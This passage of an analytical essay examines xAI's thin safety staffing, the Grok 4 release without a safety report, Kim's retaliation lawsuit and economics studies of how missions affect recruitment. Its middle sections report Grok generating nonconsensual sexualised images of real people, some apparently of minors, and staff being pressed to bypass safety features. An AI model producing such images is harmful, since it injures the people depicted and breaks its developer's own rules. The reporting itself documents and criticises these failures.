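| 2025 | Two or three for most of the year | Ba, with Norman Mu, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen until December | Its risk management framework and model cards |
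| 2026 | No public figure | Ba until February | A revised framework and more model cards |

xAI did attract at least one researcher with a record in safety. Before he joined, Mu had worked with Hendrycks and others on HarmBench (2024), a standard test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. At xAI he led the team for post-training and reasoning safety, which tries to make a model behave well after it has learned from its main body of text. In his farewell post he called it a privilege to have led the team through its first official Risk Management Framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. That is a good deal of work for so few people.

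Mu left in December 2025, at about the same time as Stark, the head of product safety, and Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Gold names all three in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. None of them is known to have given safety as a reason. But Siddiqui and colleagues report that a small group of senior leaders was responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, so losing three of them was serious whatever their reasons.

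Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left xAI in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm. In his farewell post he wrote that the firm would support AI safety research and back start-ups. He said the idea came after a dinner with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, where they discussed how to build AI safely for future generations. This suggests that at least one founder besides Musk took the danger seriously. But Babuschkin also wrote warmly about xAI and Musk, so his post doesn't show that he thought the company was neglecting it.

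People who refuse to join a company seldom announce it, so refusals are harder to count than exits. At least one OpenAI employee turned xAI down in 2025, but a competitor's employee could have many reasons to refuse. The best evidence that xAI's reputation put off many safety researchers would be the company's own record of how many of them declined an offer.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

xAI's handling of Grok 4 gave other laboratories' safety researchers a reason to stay away. When it released the model in July 2025, it published no model card or other safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that earlier versions of Grok had come out without published safety testing too.

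xAI had not joined the promises that several companies made at the White House in July 2023, which included publishing such reports. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies promised to be open about their models' abilities, their inappropriate uses and the results of risk assessments. Releasing its most powerful model with no public assessment was hard to reconcile with that.

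Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major laboratories. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* describes both as alarmed that xAI had published no safety research and might not have done any.

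Hendrycks denied that. He said xAI had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, tests of whether a model could help with things like biological weapons, but he gave no results. Marks replied that outsiders could only wonder which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

Nolan points out that Google and OpenAI had also released models that year before publishing the cards that should have come with them. But they were late with a practice they had established, while xAI had not yet begun publishing cards.

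xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, which supported both sides. Hendrycks was right that xAI had tested for dangerous abilities. But the card put Grok 4's knowledge of biology well above that of human experts on some tests, and that is the kind of result outsiders would have wanted to see before the public got the model.

### Risk frameworks and outside grades

xAI was also late with its safety policy. In February 2025 it published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a final version within three months. It published the final version in August, on about the same day as the card. By then it had Mu's team to write one, so the delay may have been due as much to the team's small size as to indifference.

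The August version set numerical limits, which is more than some companies do. Besides the lenient limit on lying, it required Grok to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted requests in its tests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. Even though Grok usually did much better than this in xAI's own tests, the limit is a weak promise about the most dangerous requests, because a determined person can ask more than once. If each rewording had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, fourteen attempts would give a better than even chance of an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent), though real attempts are not independent.

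The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2025 found that no major company was adequately managing the risks of advanced AI. xAI got a D, and it got another in the December 2025 edition, when Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. Hostility towards Musk's ideas about extinction probably doesn't explain these grades, since he had given the institute $10 million for safety research in 2015. However, the index rewards companies for publishing information, so a company that does careful work in private will get a worse grade than it deserves.

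### The image scandal of December 2025 and January 2026

Until late December 2025, critics had mostly warned about what xAI's lack of safety staff might lead to. Then users of X found that they could tag Grok under a photograph and ask it to edit the person's clothes. Many asked for women in bikinis or underwear, without the women's consent, and Grok posted the results as public replies.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images that showed people, 53 per cent showed someone in minimal clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that in the eleven days from 29 December Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, roughly three a second, of which 23,000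 appeared to show children. X had sued the Centre in 2023 and lost, so the Centre was not friendly to X, but the two organisations worked separately and both found the problem on a large scale.

xAI's own rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. The failure was therefore one of enforcement, and Siddiqui and colleagues trace it to choices xAI had made over the previous year. The company had at first told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's work, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped this precaution. One person who worked on the image generator said that requests to "undress" someone were common from that spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time.

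Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. They had trouble finding out which team at xAI to take their concerns to. X usually checks images against a database of known abuse images, but this was of limited help because newly generated images have no match there. Early in January, an xAI employee answered a complaint by saying the team was looking into tightening the guardrails.

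Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can build a system that checks whether an image contains a child and, if so, makes the model more cautious. The check slows replies, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. One person with knowledge of xAI said Musk had "been unhappy about over-censoring" for a long time, and had complained about the limits on the image and video generator at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal.

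Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixed bugs at once when hostile prompts got past its rules. xAI first restricted image generation to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January the company announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from putting real people in revealing clothing. The Post found that Americans could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app.

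California's attorney general, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission all opened investigations. SpaceX later warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. During the scandal, however, average daily downloads of Grok rose by 72 per cent between December and the first nineteen days of January, and Musk celebrated its place in the app rankings.

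### Whether Musk saw safety as censorship

In February 2026, days after SpaceX bought xAI, The Verge published the accounts of two former employees. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the image model or the chatbot, and that this was because Musk wanted Grok to be less restrained, since to him "safety means censorship, in a sense" (quoted by Tangermann in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*).

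If that is true, it comes close to explaining how Musk's complaints about "woke" AI are connected to the neglect of safety at xAI. He had accused other companies of teaching their models to lie out of politeness, and he would have applied the same suspicion to safety measures that had nothing to do with politics.

But this is thin evidence for a claim about what Musk thinks. It comes from one anonymous person, who didn't say whether Musk had put it that way or this was an impression. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* reports that both sources had left the company, at least one of them before the departures that prompted the story. That person could not have seen the latest changes. Taken literally, "zero safety" was also untrue, since xAI had published model cards and trained Grok to refuse some dangerous requests.

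Other reporting supports a weaker version. Gold's source independently described Musk's anger at "over-censoring", and Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and is in a custody dispute with him, told the Post that he would show her messages telling engineers to make Grok more "based". Neither says he objected to tests for biological weapons. Musk may have seen content rules as censorship without objecting to work on catastrophic risks.

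The Post's investigation also offers a commercial explanation for the looser rules. After leaving his government role in May 2025, Musk repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. The instructions for Grok's best-known companion told it to expect a user's undivided adoration and to be extremely jealous. A company that wanted to keep people talking would loosen its rules on sexual content even if its owner had no opinion about censorship, though an owner who already disliked the rules would find loosening them easier.

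Musk replied to the accounts by saying that safety is everyone's job at xAI, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). This view has some merit, because a safety department without power can reassure outsiders while engineers ignore it, and an engineer who feels responsible for a model will catch problems that a separate team never sees. But X's safety staff had not known whom to contact at xAI about the image tools, and someone has to be responsible for answering such messages even when everyone shares the work of safety.

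### Money, overwork and dismissals

The Verge's sources said that many people at xAI had become disillusioned by its focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. At least eleven engineers and two co-founders, Ba and Wu, announced their departures in the same week, but those who publicly explained why they left mostly gave other reasons.

Kazemi, the engineer who thought all the laboratories were doing the same work, said he was bored. Another former employee wanted to work on "accelerating science". A third, who was starting an AI infrastructure company called Nuraline with former colleagues, wrote that he had seen "raw intelligence can get lobotomized by the finest human errors", according to *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. People often call an AI model lobotomised when they think its training has made it too restrained, so he may have been complaining about too many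 restrictions, though the remark is vague.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI also gave people the money to leave. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that several of those who left used money from the deal to start companies. Someone who has been unhappy for a year may leave when their shares become valuable, in which case unhappiness is still the reason and the money only affects the timing.

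Overwork was another plausible cause of departures. The Post reported that Musk sometimes slept at the office in 2025, that work regularly ran through nights and weekends, and that managers advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer. Musk said that he had reorganised the company to work faster and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". Those people did not choose to leave, so their departures are evidence of what Musk wanted from his staff, but little evidence of what they thought of him.

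Ba's departure is also hard to interpret because he led research as well as safety, at a company under pressure to produce better models. In his farewell post, he thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team. All eleven of Musk's co-founders eventually left, so the departures of the safety-minded ones don't show that they were more likely to leave than the rest. To find out, we would need to compare how often safety staff and similar engineers left over the same months, and to know who replaced the safety staff.

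The three December departures fit a safety explanation better because they came from one small part of the company, before the SpaceX deal. They also came before the image scandal, so outrage over it can't be the reason. Mu's proud farewell does not read like a protest, but people who want to keep working in a small industry are usually polite when they leave.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

One former employee, Kim, said publicly that he lost his job over safety. He sued xAI and SpaceX in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. He accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages.

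Kim alleges that he rose to a leading position within months of joining in 2024 and complained repeatedly about the lack of guardrails on Grok. According to the lawsuit, as Reuters reports in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction. Kim says that Ba, his supervisor, fired him abruptly in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

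The complaint is unexpectedly favorable to Musk, because Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing and that Ba flouted his directives. If so, Ba, the co-founder responsible for safety, was the obstacle, and the claim that Musk saw safety as censorship would need qualifying. Kim and The Verge's source could both be right if Musk wanted tests for weapons but disliked limits on offensive or sexual content. Alternatively, Kim's lawyers may have had a tactical reason to present him as an employee following the chief executive's orders.

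In October Kim testified to the New York City Council that he had built systems for training Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports his testimony that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would "kill us all anyway". He also said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features.

If Kim quoted his boss accurately, the remark resembles Musk's argument for being the first to build an uncontrollable AI, but is bleaker. Someone who shares Musk's premise could also conclude that there is no point in trying to make the AI safe. This is a practical danger for any company whose leaders often talk about extinction.

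xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lawsuit. SpaceX had a second opportunity to answer at the council, which had invited the main AI companies to a hearing on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear, while the council had to subpoena SpaceX's AI division, according to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*. The division missed that hearing and sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs, to a second one on 16 October. She testified under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed this was a lie.

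Castillo Madrid may have been telling the truth, since a government-affairs manager would not necessarily know why an engineer lost his job a year earlier. The company's decision to send him to a safety hearing is stranger, since he had not heard of a widely reported safety lawsuit whose plaintiff was due to speak the same day. Reports of the hearing mention no ruling or settlement, so Kim's claims remain allegations.

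Kim has an interest in the outcome because he wants damages and because the Center for AI Safety announced him as its new president the week before he sued. The appointment is also mild evidence in his favour. Hendrycks, who runs the centre, had advised xAI throughout Kim's time there, so he was well placed to know if Kim's story was false, and it would be odd for his organisation to choose Kim if it was.

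### The warning to SpaceX's investors

In May 2026, about three weeks before Kim sued, two former OpenAI employees and several non-profits tried to persuade investors that safety at xAI was a financial problem. WIRED reports that their open letter described "unpriced risks" in SpaceX's coming share sale. Adler and Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, signed it through Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit they had just founded to set common safety standards. Encode AI, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology joined them.

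Hedley said that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among the leading developers, and that it had far more safety incidents than its market share would suggest. The letter cited Grok's remarks about South Africa, the sexualised images and the small safety team. It also criticised xAI for not publishing a detailed plan to reduce the risk of people using its models in cyberattacks. By then, at least 37 American attorneys general had demanded that xAI protect women and children from its image tools.

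The letter's signatories asked SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep building frontier models, since it had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted xAI to publish a plan for safety and governance.

This group is hard to dismiss as OpenAI's allies, even though former OpenAI employees might be expected to favour their old employer. Encode had supported Musk in court in December 2024, when he was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. The letter also credited xAI with improvements, including a wider agreement to let the US government test its models before release, and said its record had not ruled out "a better future for the company". SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond.

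Investors were not deterred, and SpaceX raised $75 billion on 12 June. A few days later SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing had not mentioned the exodus of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Most buyers presumably cared much more about rockets and satellites. A company that can raise that much money with a poor safety record has little financial reason to hire safety researchers, unless fines or lost markets later make neglecting safety expensive.

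### Safety hiring after the scandal

Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI responded to the image scandal by pushing to recruit for its AI safety team and advertising new jobs, including one for a manager to deal with law enforcement. One advertisement was for an engineer to build models that detect "violative content in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety".

This is trust-and-safety work. Musk had cut many such jobs at Twitter, but xAI was now creating them after a failure that had brought in regulators on three fronts. If xAI had once meant to do without such people, it changed its mind when the consequences became clear. The advertisements don't show how many people it hired or whether those hired could stop a release.

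The company's later results suggest that someone there was also doing the other kind of safety work. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim, made when it released the model in September 2026, that new safeguards had helped Grok 4.7 set records on LatchBio and HackerBench. These two tests measure how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and computer security. Kim said xAI had ignored him in this area a year earlier, so either the company had improved a great deal or its position had never been as bad as he alleged.

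It had made less progress with images. At the October hearing Menin showed that Grok could produce a sexualised picture of her within seconds, nine months after xAI announced that it was blocking such edits on X. Castillo Madrid said the company's safety team could look into it.

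## What studies show about mission statements and recruitment

The engineers xAI tried to hire for safety work after the image scandal could also have applied to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Economists have studied how much an employer's purpose affects where people choose to work for about twenty years, mostly among people who earn far less than these engineers.

A stated mission can affect who works at a company (sorting) if people who share it apply more often, accept less pay or stay longer. It can also affect what employees work on (direction) if they use it to choose between projects. For example, a physicist might take a pay cut to join a company whose mission is to understand the universe, and later cite that mission to win computing time for physics. Sorting can happen without direction, since a company may attract people who love science and then assign them all to build a chatbot.

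Nearly all the research is about which people join which organisations, or how hard they work on tasks chosen for them. A mission's effect on which projects people choose is harder to study, because a researcher needs to know which projects they considered and turned down. One well-documented case is from 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. They cited the company's motto, "Don't be evil", and Google decided not to renew the contract. Although the motto is vague, many employees agreed that it ruled out this work. It is hard to think of a profitable product that xAI's mission, "to understand the true nature of the universe", rules out, because a company can say that almost any such product pays for the science.

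### The motivated-agents model

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, gave the best-known theoretical account of sorting. They had public bureaucracies and non-profits in mind, whose staff often believe in what the organisation does. A simplified version goes like this:

1. A worker decides how hard to work. Effort makes a project more likely to succeed, but each extra bit is more unpleasant than the last.
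2. The employer can see whether the project succeeds but not how hard the worker tried, so it offers a bonus for success.
3. A worker who shares the mission also gets personal satisfaction from success, which acts like a bonus the employer doesn't have to pay.
4. The employer can therefore offer this worker a smaller bonus and still get more effort.

Suppose one laboratory's mission is to prove theorems and another's is to build products. Ada cares about the first mission and Ben about the second. A successful project is worth $80,000 to either employer. It also gives a worker who cares about the mission satisfaction worth *s* = $40,000, and gives other workers none. To reach a probability of success *p*, a worker must make an effort that he or she would pay 50*p*² thousand dollars to avoid.

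If the bonus is *b*, the worker's best choice is *p* = (*b* + *s*)/100, with *b* and *s* in thousands. The employer's expected gain is (80 − *b*) × *p*, which is highest when *b* = (80 − *s*)/2.

| Worker | Satisfaction from success | Best bonus for the employer | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the mission | $40,000 | $20,000 | 60% | $36,000 |
| Doesn't care about it | $0 | $40,000 | 40% | $16,000 |
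| Dislikes it | −$20,000 | $50,000 | 30% | $9,000 |

If Ada starts at the product laboratory and Ben at the theorem laboratory, everyone gains when they swap jobs. Each employer expects $20,000 more, and each worker is $10,000 better off after accounting for effort, despite the smaller bonus. *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2013) added the last row to the original model to allow for workers who find a job more unpleasant because it helps the wrong cause.

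Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching employees to a mission can make an organisation resistant to change. Suppose the theorem laboratory decides to build products. Ada no longer gets satisfaction from the work, and at her old bonus her chance of success falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The laboratory has to double her bonus or replace her, and she has good reason to oppose the change. A company that recruits mathematicians and then starts building anime companions should expect to pay them more or lose them.

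### Cheap and costly statements

The model assumes that Ada can tell which laboratory is which. But the product laboratory also wants her to believe that it loves theorems, because she would then accept half the bonus. Both laboratories can say so without spending anything, so both probably will, and their statements won't help Ada tell them apart.

Suppose 20 of 100 new AI companies would really give their staff time for basic science. If all 100 put science in their mission statements, an applicant who reads one still has only a one in five chance of having found a sincere company. Now suppose companies can also promise, in their employment contracts, that researchers may use a tenth of the company's computing power as they like. All 20 sincere companies make the promise, but only 10 of the other 80 do, because it is expensive. An applicant who sees the promise has a two in three chance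 (20 out of 30) of having found a sincere company.

A company can show commitment to its mission by giving something up for it. It can become a benefit corporation, as xAI was for less than a year after its launch, though this may constrain it little if nobody enforces the directors' duties. It can give researchers a right to publish, which lets competitors read their results. It can also set aside a budget for the mission. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The team broke up less than a year later, and Fortune reported that it had never received close to that share. A promised budget is evidence of commitment only if outsiders can check that the money or processors were delivered.

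Refusing revenue is probably the most convincing way for a company to show commitment to its mission, because customers and competitors can see it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, risking a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. But companies can later reverse such commitments. Google promised after the Maven protest not to build AI for weapons, then removed the promise from its principles in February 2025.

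### What scientists give up to publish

The best evidence that scientists will accept less money for a costly promise, such as freedom to publish, comes from biology. The most sought-after scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so a simple comparison of salaries can't show this trade-off. Suppose Ana is offered $120,000 by a company that lets her publish and $150,000 by one that doesn't. Ben, who is less in demand, is offered $80,000 with publishing and $100,000 without. If Ana takes the job with publishing and Ben takes the one without, a survey of their salaries will show that scientists who publish earn 20 per cent more, even though each of them would have to give up 20 per cent to publish.

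Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) uses a survey of postdoctoral biologists to compare all the job offers each person received, including the ones they turned down. Offers from employers with a stronger commitment to science paid less, and this held when he left out university jobs. The salary reduction for permission to publish is usually quoted as about a quarter. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

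Individual scientists differ widely from the average. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists on how much more an industrial employer would have to pay them if it restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued it mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less than those who wanted to advance knowledge, presumably because money can more easily replace a career advantage. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more.

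These studies are more relevant to xAI than those on charities, because its founders came from a field where people publish. But the biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish, and xAI's mission statement promised no such freedom. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that restricts publishing is in effect giving a pay cut to anyone who values it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

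### Stuffing envelopes for the wrong candidate

Carpenter and Gong studied how much a mission affects effort when people can't choose their employer. They used the 2012 American presidential election because almost everyone had an opinion about the missions of Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's campaigns. They surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont about their politics, and a few weeks later randomly assigned 207 of them to one of the campaigns. Each student had 15 minutes to address and stuff letters to independent voters in a contested Ohio county. Everyone earned $20, and about half also earned 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

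Students matched with the candidate they preferred finished 15.6 letters on average, 72 per cent more than the 9.1 that mismatched students finished. Much of the gap came from people who refused to work. About a third of the mismatched students finished no letters, compared with only one of the 104 matched students. Among students who did some work, the matched ones finished 19 per cent more.

Payment per letter raised the mismatched students' output by 86 per cent, from 6.3 letters to 11.8, but raised the matched students' output by only 13 per cent. The motivated-agents model predicts roughly this pattern, since money matters most to people who get nothing else out of the work.

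Carpenter and Gong then looked separately at students who had kept all of the $100 that they could have shared with a campaign in the survey. These students presumably cared less about politics. Compared with them, students working for their preferred candidate produced 27 per cent more and students working for the opponent produced 43 per cent less. This comparison is less certain, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to care about politics. The averages were 15.8 letters for a match, 12.8 for the less political students and 7.3 for a mismatch. An employer who hired at random would therefore need almost two supporters for every opponent before a political mission raised total output.

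Mismatched students who felt more strongly, as measured by how much of the $100 they had given to their preferred candidate, finished fewer letters for the other one. Among matched students, the size of the gift made no difference.

People who oppose a cause seldom apply to work for it, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much a mission affects a company's daily output. It is better evidence of who would apply. Carpenter and Gong also cite an experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Michael Kosfeld, in which people who cared about a cause worked significantly harder only when firms could screen them by offering contracts with worse pay. A company that wants employees who believe in its mission might do better to pay slightly less than its competitors, because people who work there for the money will leave.

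It also matters whether the boss believes in the mission. *What drives motivated agents*, another experiment, separated the satisfaction of working for a good cause from the satisfaction of working for someone who shares it, and found that people mostly cared about the second. A physicist at xAI would then want to know whether Musk cares about science, as well as whether her work helps it. She might learn more about his commitment from how he spends his time than from the company's website.

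### Lower wages for a good employer

One well-known experiment appears to contradict the idea that easily made statements carry no information. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Burbano worked with a real start-up that advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, read that the company sought to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment". Among the 79 people in the final sample, those who had read the message asked for $73 on average and the others for $131, so the message cut the average bid by 44 per cent.

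The effect was very large even though the company had done nothing to back up its statement, but a few very high bids in the group without the message account for a good part of it. When Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2 per cent of bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants, the gap fell from $57 to $33. The message also promised excellent service to customers, so she couldn't be sure which part had lowered the bids.

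Burbano found a smaller effect in her larger experiment. Posing as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for cents, she asked 434 workers for the lowest payment they would accept for a minute of interpreting images. Those who had read about the company's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents, and the rest asked for 15.8. The difference of about 12 per cent was only marginally significant. But workers with perfect approval ratings responded more strongly. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than the others, and the message reduced that gap by about 6 cents.

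Altruism may have had little to do with it. Nearly half of the workers who had read the charity message agreed that it was a sign the employer was trustworthy, and they asked for about 3 cents less than those who did not agree. People who work for strangers online have good reason to worry about getting paid, and the message gave them at least some evidence about the employer. Applicants to xAI already knew much more. By July 2023 Musk had been a public figure for decades and had recently dismissed most of Twitter's staff, so one sentence on a website could not have added much to what they knew.

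### ESG and politics in job advertisements

*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023), a study in Brazil, is relevant to Musk's view that freedom from ESG pressure is an advantage of xAI. Job seekers on Catho, the country's largest job platform, rated made-up advertisements that differed in pay, perks and signs of ESG practices, such as a certificate. They had a reason to answer honestly because Catho used their ratings to match them with real jobs. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, they valued an ESG signal as much as extra pay equal to 10 per cent of average wages, about the same as a private pension plan.

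The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. In a follow-up, *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, Colonnelli and colleagues found that ESG divided job seekers more than any other perk. Almost everyone wants a pension or medical benefits to a similar degree, according to *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The two exceptions among the other perks were working from home, which women valued more, and personal development programmes, which graduates valued more.

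Researchers at American AI companies are highly educated, and political donations by technology workers suggest that most are liberal, so many of them probably resemble the Brazilians who cared most about ESG. But the experiment only compared companies that displayed ESG practices with companies that didn't mention them. It didn't include an employer who called ESG a scam, and open hostility could put people off more than silence does.

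Burbano's *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021) is closer to Musk's case. She hired about 780 people through Upwork, another freelance site, surveyed their views on social and political issues, and told some of them that their employer had taken a position. Workers who disagreed with it became less motivated, and those who agreed showed no significant gain. It made no difference whether the employer was for or against the issue, according to Columbia Business School, where Burbano teaches. Carpenter and Gong did find a gain among supporters, but their students were working directly for the cause, while Burbano's workers were doing ordinary tasks for a company that had taken a position, which also describes most work on Grok.

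Steimer (2025) describes a study by Tommaso Bondi, Burbano and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on how people judge companies that take political stances. Staying neutral was often safest, at least on issues that split the public about evenly. Putting money behind a stance strengthened both favorable and unfavorable reactions. Because lawsuits cost money, xAI's suit against Colorado's discrimination law should have drawn stronger reactions from supporters and opponents than Musk's posts about "woke" AI did.

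### Where AI researchers went

There is much less evidence about AI researchers. Surveys show that they distinguish between employers on moral grounds. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. The researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, but little in Facebook or national militaries. A separate survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most AI professionals in American industry were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects, and were more willing to work on humanitarian ones. Both surveys predate xAI, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of researchers why they accepted or refused a job there.

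Career records are more direct evidence. In May 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round.

Anthropic has the most explicit safety mission of these companies, so the figures fit the theory that a mission keeps people. But DeepMind kept staff almost as well with a different mission, and some of its London staff have contracts that stop them from joining a competitor for up to a year, which gives them a reason to stay apart from the mission. Company size also affects how many people move in each direction. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic and the same share of each moved to the other, four people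 would go to Anthropic for every one who went to OpenAI, even if both were equally attractive.

xAI's founders looked just as loyal after two years. Nine of the eleven were still there in July 2025, or 82 per cent, and all nine had gone by the end of the following March. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company in 2025, more than four years after they started it. Founders are unusual employees, but the 50 or more other researchers and engineers who left after SpaceX bought xAI would be a quarter of the 200 technical employees Devin Kim counted, though the company had probably grown since then.

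Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025 was close to an experiment. It offered a few researchers at other laboratories packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but at least eight OpenAI researchers left for Meta within weeks. Anthropic lost fewer, and its co-founder Benjamin Mann's explanation was that the best outcome at Meta was to make money, while at Anthropic it was to affect the future of humanity.

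He may be right, but his colleagues who turned down money also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Shares worth $5 million in March would have been worth almost $15 million by September, before allowing for dilution from new shares. We would learn more from Anthropic's retention in a year when its value fell.

Musk explained xAI's success in hiring mostly in commercial terms. In August 2025 he wrote that many strong engineers from Meta were joining xAI without "insane" initial pay, and added that xAI's market value had much more room to grow than Meta's. Their willingness to join without such pay therefore isn't clear evidence that the mission attracted them.

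### From fifteen cents to a million dollars

The experiments all involved minor jobs. Burbano's Mechanical Turk workers were bargaining over a minute's work, and Middlebury's students could refuse to stuff envelopes and still collect $20. A researcher who chooses an AI laboratory is committing years of a career, and can ask former colleagues what it is like to work there.

The percentages therefore don't apply to the researchers xAI wanted. If a mission is worth 10 per cent of pay, someone who earns $1 million a year will give up $100,000 for it, but won't turn down an offer of several times their salary. But a researcher who already has $10 million may care less about another million than a data-entry worker cares about $50, so a mission could be worth far more than 10 per cent of pay to such a researcher.

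In three different groups, the people with the most choice cared more than average about something other than pay. Burbano's best workers gave up the most money, the most capable life scientists put the highest price on publishing, and the best-educated Brazilians cared most about ESG. This pattern seems likely to hold for leading AI researchers, who have more choice than almost anyone.

But averages are a poor guide to a very small group. If 300 people in the world could help found a leading laboratory and 90 per cent of them refused to work for Musk, 30 would remain, more than the eleven he needed. If 40 of the 300 specialised in safety and the same share of them refused, four would remain. So an unpopular employer can hire an excellent founding team and still struggle to staff a safety department.

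### A mission that is broad in science and narrow in politics

Hardly anyone objects to understanding the universe, so the mission is pleasant but does little to sort applicants. Carpenter and Gong chose an election over a charity such as the American Cancer Society because nobody would have disagreed with the charity. In the published version of their paper (2016), they recommend a clear mission, but xAI's is clear mainly about the scale of its ambition.

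xAI's political reputation would have a much stronger effect on who wants to work there, mostly by driving people away. Burbano's results suggest that opponents of Musk's politics would lose motivation, while his supporters would work about as hard as before. People in AI ethics and trust and safety should react most strongly, since Musk had attacked the purpose of their jobs as well as their opinions. They might still work for xAI, but more of them would be there for the pay.

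The two parts can also work against each other in one person. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a scientist gets $40,000 worth of satisfaction from xAI's science but loses $20,000 worth because she dislikes its politics. The best bonus for xAI to offer her is $30,000, her chance of success is 50 per cent, and xAI expects to gain $25,000, more than it would from someone who cared about neither. If she stops believing in the science, only the dislike remains, so the best bonus rises to $50,000 and xAI's expected gain falls to $9,000. A company with this mix of missions can recruit well at the start, but it has more to lose than an ordinary company when it neglects the science.

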